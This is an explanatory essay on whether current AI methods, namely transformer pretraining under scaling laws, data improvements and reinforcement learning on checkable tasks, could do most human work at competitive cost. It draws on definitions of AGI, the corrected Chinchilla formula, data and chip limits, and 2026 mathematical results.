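# Could Current AI Methods Do Most Human Work at Competitive Cost, or Are New Breakthroughs Needed?

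## What is claimed, and what would count as a breakthrough

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people use their minds for. For most of the field's history, each system did one thing, such as playing chess or sorting letters by postcode. The leading systems of 2026 are general in that one model can write software, summarise a contract and prove a theorem. The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions differ considerably. The leading systems all come from one family of methods. Researchers disagree about whether those methods can be extended until machines do most of the work people are now paid to do, at a price that competes with wages, or whether somebody must first discover something new about how machines learn or reason.

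### How a current system is made and used

Current AI methods start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network on examples, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors, rather than writing its rules by hand. Most leading systems use a design called the transformer, introduced in 2017. Its attention mechanism calculates how relevant each part of a text is to the part being processed.

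The big companies publish little about their recipes. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published nearly all of theirs in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, so the stages there come with numbers. The largest model has about 375 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for any one token. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word.)

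The first and broadest stage was pretraining, in which the model learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. The team's own software generated some of this text, producing roughly 10 trillion tokens for the model family's training data. A shorter stage followed, on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI systems working through tasks.

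The K2 Team then used reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. The model acts in an environment such as a search engine, a sealed-off computer or a simulated customer. A program scores the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team trained five specialist copies this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when unsure. They merged the copies by combining their weights, which took a few minutes, then trained the merged model on worked demonstrations.

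Pretraining used most of the computation in that project, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that over the past year the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining as the most expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise attributes recent gains increasingly to the later stages and to extra computation at the time of use. So "scaling up", which once meant a bigger model and more text, now also covers more later-stage training and more computation during use.

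After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Running the finished model is called inference. On hard problems, a current model first writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", which takes more computation and often gives a better answer. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software that connects it to tools such as a web browser, a command line and a place to store notes. The model outputs a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model stops.

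### Three claims that can come apart

The optimistic answer contains three claims:

1. Systems built in this way could do most human work.
2. They could do it at or below the cost of employing people.
3. Nobody needs a new theoretical idea to get there.

The claim about ability could be true even if the claim about cost is false. A system might do everything an accountant does but cost more to run than the accountant earns. Machines might also be far cheaper than people at every task they can do, but able to do only a third of the tasks people do. If a new idea is needed, it might be one that lowers cost. A method that does the work at a thousand times the cost of a person would need either such an idea or a long period of falling computing prices before employers had a reason to use it.

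Existing definitions combine these claims differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, describes one threshold at which AI could automate almost all remote cognitive work "given adequate resources", regardless of cost. The definition in the best-known survey of AI researchers requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

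All three claims concern what could happen, so slow adoption would not refute them. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment and from its effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may, they note, both be right. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and staff checked it; it is more useful as a map of positions than as an authority for any of them.)

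### What "most human work" could mean

OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still names AGI as the mission but does not define it in terms of labour.

As Sarma and colleagues point out, the charter's wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. The choice of unit can decide the answer. Take an invented economy of 100 workers. Forty sit at desks and earn $90,000 each; sixty work with their hands and earn $40,000 each. Every job consists of ten tasks that take equal time. Suppose an AI system can do nine of the ten tasks in each desk job and three of the ten in each manual job (the paperwork, say). Then:

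- by tasks, it can do 54% of the work;
- by wages, it can do 66%;
- by jobs, it can do 0%, because every job still contains something that needs a person.

If only desk work is counted, the share of tasks the system can do rises to 90%, but the share of jobs it can do in full stays at zero. An enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore describe the same system very differently and both be accurate.

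Full automation of labour is the strictest standard, since it requires machines to be able to take over every occupation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the median date in the survey just mentioned was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply, and 2116 for full automation of labour. In principle, a machine that met the first description would nearly meet the second, so the 69-year gap suggests that people answer differently when they picture a whole occupation than when they picture a list of tasks.

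The other large choice is whether to include physical work. Researchers who measure AI's effect on jobs usually start by sorting work by how much of it happens on a screen. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on real work tasks, uses the share of an occupation's tasks that are digital. As expected, occupations with a high share involve more analysis and less manual work. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) grades individual tasks from 0 to 2. Writing technical documentation gets a 2. Tasks that need physical manipulation or bodily presence get a 0, but so do tasks that need creative synthesis or common-sense reasoning. Whether AI lacks those two mental abilities is part of the dispute. Because the index includes them, a low score does not always mean that a job is physical.

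*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a small growth model to illustrate how much longer physical work could take to automate than cognitive work. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find effortless, such as grasping an object, are often the hardest for machines.) The model assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation to automate as an hour of cognitive work. Under that assumption, machines could do cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In between, workers keep roughly half of all income. These dates follow from the assumed numbers and are not forecasts. Still, someone could consistently expect machines to do desk work within fifteen years but not all work this century, so the first claim needs a separate answer for each.

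Several definitions of AGI leave jobs out entirely. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, divided into ten equally weighted abilities. It calls AI that meets this standard human-level, as distinct from "economy-level", and excludes motor skills. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall and zero on storing new long-term memories. A system could score 100% without the specialised know-how of any profession. Another could score well below 100% and still automate a great deal of paid work, if that work didn't need the abilities it lacked. Genewein and colleagues use the median person's level across most cognitive tasks as their standard, which differs from doing a trained specialist's job for less than the specialist's salary.

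Aguilera Briones tested the strong claim that current systems already amount to AGI against several of these definitions. The claim passed only where the standard was performance on tasks. Under the economic standard, the result was indeterminate for lack of evidence that AI had replaced labour. One person did all the scoring. The sources are from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts have aged, but the answer still depends on the definition used.

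### Prosaic AGI

The question of whether new ideas are needed took its present form in November 2016, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked what would follow if people built AGI with roughly the methods they already had. He called this "prosaic" AGI, meaning a system that can replicate human behaviour and whose construction reveals nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He had in mind something like the reinforcement learning of the time, with enough computing power and a lot of adjustment.

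Christiano put the chance of this happening above 10%, though he did not predict that it would. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation did surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how to think. He also had a practical motive. If AGI might arrive without any new insight, safety researchers did not need to wait for one. They could already write down roughly what the code would look like and study how it might go wrong.

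His test is more permissive than it first appears, because an invention counts as a breakthrough only if it taught us something new about *intelligence*. The transformer, introduced the year after he wrote, changed what networks could do, but it is hard to argue that it explained how thinking works; it is a better way of moving information around inside a network. By that reasoning, almost everything since 2016 has been prosaic. A critic can fairly answer that a rule that counts so many new inventions as prosaic is in danger of never being wrong, so we need some way of grading the inventions.

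### Three sizes of breakthrough

The smallest advances that people call breakthroughs are better engineering and better data. More computation belongs here too, since developers can plan for its effects with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Much of *K2-Horizon* is work of this kind, including synthetic text, a better mix of sources and a quick way to merge specialist models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, and they attribute most of that fall to many incremental changes combined.

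A new algorithm within deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is a bigger step. The transformer is the standard example. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives two later examples. In 2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences as the score, made text predictors follow instructions. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason at length, and then letting it do so, improved its results in mathematics and coding. Each of these was a new idea about how to train or run a network, but kept the network and the basic way of adjusting its weights.

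A different paradigm would replace those foundations. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a learning method that does away with backpropagation, the calculation of how much each weight contributed to an error. The paper treats all current developments as evolution within one lineage. But its list of events that would open a new era also includes AGI itself. Under that rule, current methods could never reach AGI, because any methods that reached it would no longer count as current. The rule settles the question by definition, so it is best left aside.

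If a breakthrough means a new idea about how machines learn or reason, a new algorithm or paradigm counts, but more data or better engineering does not. A good part of the public argument comes from people who have different ones of these four in mind. Genewein and colleagues report "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. The missing ingredients they list include continual learning (learning after deployment without losing earlier skills) and a much larger working memory. They class these as "evolutions" of the current paradigm, because large research communities are already working on them with the biggest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely new architectures or training procedures, which they expect mainly if the evolutions stop producing gains. People who say new ideas are needed and people who say the present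 paradigm may be enough can therefore both cite this passage.

The camps that Sarma and colleagues describe overlap in the same way. Their "scaling maximalists" expect more computation to do most of the work but allow for incremental improvements to algorithms. Their "paradigm shift advocates" mostly still expect to reach AGI through deep learning, but disagree about how radical the additions must be. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known members of the second camp, holds that models which generate text token by token can never reach human-level intelligence. He argues that they lack grounding in the senses, the ability to plan, and a world model, which is an internal model of how an environment behaves that can predict the results of actions. His proposed replacement is also a trained neural network, but it learns abstract representations from observation instead of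 predicting tokens. By the grading used here, he is asking for a new algorithm, though a big one, and he objects to language models much more than to deep learning.

The line between a paradigm shift and an evolution of current methods is not sharp. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models among the possible paradigm shifts and robust internal world models among the evolutions. The size of the missing idea still matters, because it affects how long we should expect to wait. Deep learning has produced three major new algorithms since 2017, counting the transformer, learning from human feedback and trained reasoning. The list was made with hindsight, but it suggests that if one or two more are needed, the delay would be some years. There is no similar record for replacing the foundations, because networks trained by backpropagation have stayed in use throughout that period. Genewein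 and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts close to impossible to predict.

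## Pretraining: what more computation and data buy

Developers can predict the results of pretraining better than those of any other stage. Before an expensive run, they train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the large model's error at guessing the next token. That error doesn't directly measure how well the model does work that people pay for. The argument that more pretraining leads to machines that can do most jobs therefore depends on how the error relates to useful abilities, and on how much further developers can reduce it.

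### The formula

During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss is better, but the loss cannot reach zero because text is not fully predictable. For example, a sentence that begins "My sister is called" can continue in thousands of reasonable ways.

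Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself.
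- A/N^α is the extra error due to the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra error due to training on a limited amount of text.

Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from the training runs. The exponents α and β set how quickly each kind of error shrinks.

The published estimates contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a chart and found that the original fit did not match them well. Hoffmann's team had rounded one exponent too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected version is:

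L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with N weights trained on D tokens needs roughly 6 × N × D operations. Using ten times the weights and ten times the data requires a hundred times the computation. Increasing each tenfold shrinks the size term to 45% of what it was and the data term to 43%. The table starts from Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions, and applies the corrected formula.

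| Weights | Tokens | Computation | Error from size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | unlimited | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |

A hundred times the computation thus removes slightly more than half of the reducible error (the part above E), lowering the loss by 0.088. The next hundredfold removes the same proportion of what is left, which lowers the loss by only 0.039. The first hundredfold raises the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token only from 13.9% to 15.2%, and removing all the reducible error would raise it to about 16.2%. The gain from more computation could be trivial or enormous, depending on which abilities a model needs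 to get the remaining tokens right.

The last row shows why data matters so much. Without more training text, even an infinitely large model does worse than a model ten times the original size trained on ten times as much text.

Developers had been training their models on too little text. Following earlier advice to put most of any extra computation into size, DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the text. This better division of the budget let Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, scoring more than seven points higher on a large set of exam-style questions, and the smaller model was also cheaper to run.

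The formula's details can still be improved, and *Skaling* (2026) offers a variant that in most cases extrapolates with smaller errors. But the underlying regularity looks solid. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests how far the original analysis depends on its details and confirms the advice to scale size and data together. More impressively, the Marin team publicly registered a prediction before its largest run, with 25 billion weights and 600 billion tokens, and came within 0.2% of the final loss, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of an open family of models. The team based the prediction on experiments that needed 300 times less computation than the run itself.

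### The argument that scale is enough

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described a pattern that recurred several times in seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helped at first, but progress stalled, and a cruder method that could use more computation overtook theirs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods of search and learning, because computation keeps getting cheaper and these methods can use as much as is available.

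Sutton's claim is more modest than its reputation suggests. Search and learning are themselves ideas, and he did not say that existing learning methods would be enough.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made that stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). On this view, simple artificial neurons and simple learning rules produce intelligence when they get enough computation and varied experience. Gwern was responding to GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2 but similar in design. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do that. It could also do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and write code that mostly worked.

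Gwern's explanation is that memorising works well for predicting text only when there is not much of it. A network can store thousands of sums as a lookup table. But a big enough dataset contains more sums than the network could store, and then the most efficient way to predict the next digit is to learn addition. This would explain why an ability can appear quite suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. It also means that forecasting the loss is not enough to forecast abilities. The scaling curves predicted GPT-3's loss well, but its ability to learn from examples was a surprise.

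A blogger, nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. More computation and data will keep reducing the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to E.
3. A model that got there would have a large share of all human abilities, since predicting a mathematics textbook perfectly takes the skill to write one.
4. The abilities arrive early enough on the way down to matter.

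The first three steps seemed right to nost, but the fourth did not follow from them. The interesting abilities might all appear only when the loss is very close to E, at amounts of computation nobody will ever have. People usually replied that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2, but nost pointed out that on most of the published tests, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. Perhaps scale was mainly making existing abilities easier to bring out.

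nost went on to predict that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. (Even before publishing the draft, nost no longer endorsed all of it.) That prediction has failed. Genewein and colleagues list things that AI systems have done by 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. However, these systems also had the later stages of training and computation for long reasoning. Their record supports the fourth step for current methods as a whole, and less clearly for pretraining on its own.

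ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* questions whether language models are an example of Sutton's lesson. A chess program can generate all the data it needs by playing itself, but language models learn from text that people had to write. Scaling them up has therefore made them more dependent on human knowledge. Sutton has raised the same doubt, asking whether language models will reach the limits of their data and lose out to systems that learn from experience. This is a reason the gains from scale might stop, though it doesn't change what scale has achieved so far.

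### From lower loss to useful work

To get from loss to labour, the loss has to predict test scores, and the test scores have to predict work.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which earlier researchers had tested models of many sizes. Scores improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse. Scores on the same test could also improve predictably in one team's experiments but change erratically in another's, where details such as the number of answer choices differed.

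Researchers at Apple were more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) related test accuracy directly to training computation, without using the loss. In 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights, they found that accuracy on twelve popular tests followed −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the share of correct answers, C is the training computation, and A and α are constants for each test. They used smaller runs to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by nearly six on a set of school mathematics problems.

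These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues adjusted the multiple-choice scores for guessing, and when fitting the formula they left out models that scored within five points of chance, where results are mostly noise. According to Marin, small models in that range keep scoring near chance even while the probability they give to the right answer rises smoothly. Some sudden jumps are therefore gradual improvements that have crossed a threshold. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also reports evidence that loss corresponds to capability, even across different network designs, as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

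Differences in data don't explain all of the disagreement, since Lourie and colleagues found many irregular tasks even with the data held constant. Developers can often forecast scores on a familiar test, but they cannot forecast an ability that no small model shows yet. A forecast about whole occupations would require predicting such abilities.

There is much less evidence on work itself. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks from their own professions. Some worked alone, and the others each had help from one of 13 language models. Tasks took 6.3% less time for every tenfold increase in the model's training computation. At that rate, the hundredfold increase that halves the reducible error would turn a 25-minute task into a 22-minute one. Compared with working alone, using a model raised earnings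 by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 on tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, and the smaller gain could easily have been due to chance.

The 6.3% figure is discouraging for anyone hoping to automate work by scaling, but it probably understates what extra computation does for an agent working by itself, because the experiment measured how much models helped people. The quality of the models' work rose steadily with training computation when they did the tasks alone, but the quality of what people produced with them did not improve from one generation to the next. Merali suggests that users stopped once the work was good enough. They also had only a chat window with limited tools.

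Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* describes a theoretical model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scale raises average performance but some unpredictable failures remain. An employer would then have to keep checking the work even as average performance improved. This result needs testing against real AI systems.

### What improved between 2019 and 2025

The formula treats every token as equally useful. But developers have become much better at choosing training text, and this may have mattered more than improvements to the networks.

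For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, took one published model recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers used trained classifiers to select useful pages. Patel and Han combined old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data, trained a model from scratch on each combination, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. (They could not compare losses, because models trained on different datasets are not directly comparable in that way.)

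At the study's largest computation budget, models trained on the 2025 dataset matched the score of those trained on the 2019 dataset with one-twelfth of the computation. Switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. The reduction factor from newer data was therefore 3.24 times the factor from newer models.

Patel and Han measured the joint improvement from the two savings at 1.57-fold a year. That compounds to about fifteenfold over six years, less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two savings would give. Other researchers have estimated a much faster gain in efficiency, threefold a year, and Patel and Han say their experiments were too small to capture many of the gains. Their largest experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, while Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times as many.

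The small scale could also affect the split between data and models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from clean text, whereas a huge one may do better with all the text available. Many improvements to the models were meant to keep large runs from failing or running out of memory, not to save computation in small ones. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, likewise suggests that data quality may explain most progress in software, but also that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of changes to algorithms that help more at larger scale. The ratio of 3.24 could therefore be much smaller at the size of today's leading models.

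By the grading in the previous section, better data is the smallest kind of breakthrough, so the study is evidence that pretraining improved a great deal without new ideas about how machines learn. But it provides little evidence about the value of the three major new algorithms since 2017, because its design leaves them out. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so every model in the comparison was one, and learning from human feedback and trained reasoning both come after pretraining. Beren (2025), who had argued for the importance of data a year earlier, also saw signs in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that changes to the algorithms themselves were starting to contribute more again.

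Patel finds the result encouraging. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he attributes the datasets' improvement to better filtering and better synthetic text (text that models generate), which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. The experiment supports his claim about filtering, but Patel and Han wrote that they had not investigated whether synthetic text can expand a dataset without making models worse. The gains from filtering are also limited, because most of their datasets are selected from the same archive of web pages.

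### How far training can still grow

According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5 and higher spending about 2.5. Adding a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives growth in "effective" computation of roughly tenfold a year. If that growth continues until the end of the decade, effective computation would reach a thousand times today's level, which under the corrected formula would remove about 70% of the remaining reducible error. They consider this trajectory credible, given current investment in energy production and gigawatt data centres, but think progress under current methods may equally well reach its natural limits by then.

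Chips could be the first constraint. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected growth in training computation to slow around 2029 because either money or chip factories would run short. In May 2025, it roughly estimated that AI chips used about 15% of the factories' capacity. AI chip output could then double fewer than three times before it used all of that capacity, and further growth would need new factories. AI progress might not slow until two or three years after growth in computation does.

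Text is the other constraint. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Four more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply computation by 256, and developers would need 16 times as much text to keep model size and data in balance. Starting from the 15.1 trillion tokens used for K2-Horizon, that is about 240 trillion. Developers also tend to use more text than the formula recommends, up to 100 times more according to Patel and Han, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post about Beren's essay, predicts that text will run out between 2028 and 2031 and that chip factories will also become a limit, so progress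 will slow more than people expect.

Running out of new text would not end pretraining. Developers can train on the same text several times, although dozens of repeats work worse than a larger dataset of lower average quality. They can also generate text, as the K2 Team did, but it is unclear whether this adds knowledge or mostly rearranges what the generating model learned from people. Genewein and colleagues think that systems may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow the acceleration of AI progress but probably not stop it. If these arguments are right, developers would get around the data limit mostly by using reinforcement learning.

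It is hard to tell how much the latest large pretraining runs have improved models, because the leading companies publish so little about them. Merali's experiment offers some indirect evidence. Among its 13 models, greater training computation accounted for about 56% of the yearly improvement in people's speed, so extra computation was still helping up to 2025, though that figure does not isolate pretraining. In 2025, Redwood Research listed as an open question whether the returns to pretraining were "really mostly dead", and Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning. But a model learns nothing from trial and error if every trial fails, and Beren argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed some of the time. Some of the benefit of a better pretraining run may therefore appear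 only during reinforcement learning and be attributed to it.

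## Reinforcement learning and the need for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones many times without paying a person to review each one. Software can check a proof or a computer program, but it usually can't check a legal memo or a sales call. The prospects for automating most other work therefore depend on whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to it, or whether developers can find ways to score it too.

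### One round of training

Take a competition problem whose answer is 204. The model writes, say, 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program gives each attempt 1 if its final answer is 204 and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, a widely used method, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make every token in the right attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

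The method is crude. Deep Learning with Yacine's *Why Self-Distillation Is Taking Over LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that each attempt gets a single score, which doesn't show which of the model's thousands of tokens mattered. A silly remark in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the key step. Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel out, because good steps appear more consistently in successful attempts.

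Although the program scores only the answer, the model learns to write out long reasoning. Attempts in which it checks its work or tries a second approach tend to be right more often, so training makes these habits more common. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with its R1-Zero model. According to the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, R1-Zero learned to reason in writing through large-scale reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, without any worked demonstrations first.

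A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that has to answer at once must fit the whole calculation into that amount. Writing down intermediate results allows a longer calculation, because the model can read them back and continue from there. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this to letting an employee draft and revise a report instead of dictating it in one go.

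Developers can also run many attempts side by side. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model made 1,024 attempts at a single puzzle and submitted the most common answer. Ord's ten-year-old could solve the same puzzle in a couple of minutes. The two uses of computation, training and reasoning, depend on each other. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* analyses one early case in which training improved the model somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning. Training also let the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer, and the extra length contributed most of the gain.

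### From addition to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for current methods. In 2023, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, as the mathematician Daniel Litt recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026). In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls the tipping point. Olympiad problems have known answers, though. In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that nobody had solved:

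- In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős believed that n points on a plane could form only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart, and the model showed that far more are possible. Kucharski, in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".
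- In June, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.
- By the start of August, OpenAI had solved ten problems on which, as Willison (2026) reports, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade.
- In October, OpenAI published 372 results from most broad areas of mathematics.
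- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The Navier–Stokes proof mentioned earlier came in the same year. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to early December. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

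djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This does not support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a machine can do by searching through candidates, whereas a general proof takes an argument. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share of counterexamples, 21%, for OpenAI's October release.

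The proofs also don't look like rote work to specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. The technique was already in the literature, but the model applied it in new places.

OpenAI says almost all of the October results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, as reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether its training involved a new algorithm.

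The October release also shows how much a checker helps after training. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63% (about 234) were full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A mathematician can easily discard thousands of failures if software identifies the successes. An employer would have little use for work that was good 6% of the time if there were no easy way to tell which 6% was good.

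### How much can a model learn from one bit?

Ord argues that this kind of training has little room left to scale. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he measures the information a model receives in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. In pretraining, the model learns the correct next token after every guess, but in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, it learns at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt.

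| Kind of training | Most information per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, early | 16 bits |
| Pretraining, late | about 3 bits |
| RL, attempts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
| RL, attempts of a million tokens | 0.000001 bits |

A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information per attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the score provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, which is 1 when p is 50% but only 0.08 when p is 1% or 99%. Training is therefore inefficient on tasks the model nearly always fails and on tasks it nearly always gets right. Developers must still train on the second kind to reach the reliability that many practical uses require.

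Ord also used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much performance improves with more training. On a competition mathematics test, a hundredfold increase in computation at inference raised scores from about 20% to 80%. The same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times more training computation. Ord estimated more roughly that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning computation.

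The early gains were still cheap because developers had been spending very little on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by only about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the bill by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. After that, he expected most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

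A year later, Ord looks more accurate about the costs than about their consequences. The later stages of training have become expensive, as Genewein and colleagues reported. But models went from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months, and Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each in computation. Ord's figures come from a handful of charts, some without numbers on their axes, and they describe what happens when developers add computation to a given method. The companies may have spent far more, or they may have improved the method, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

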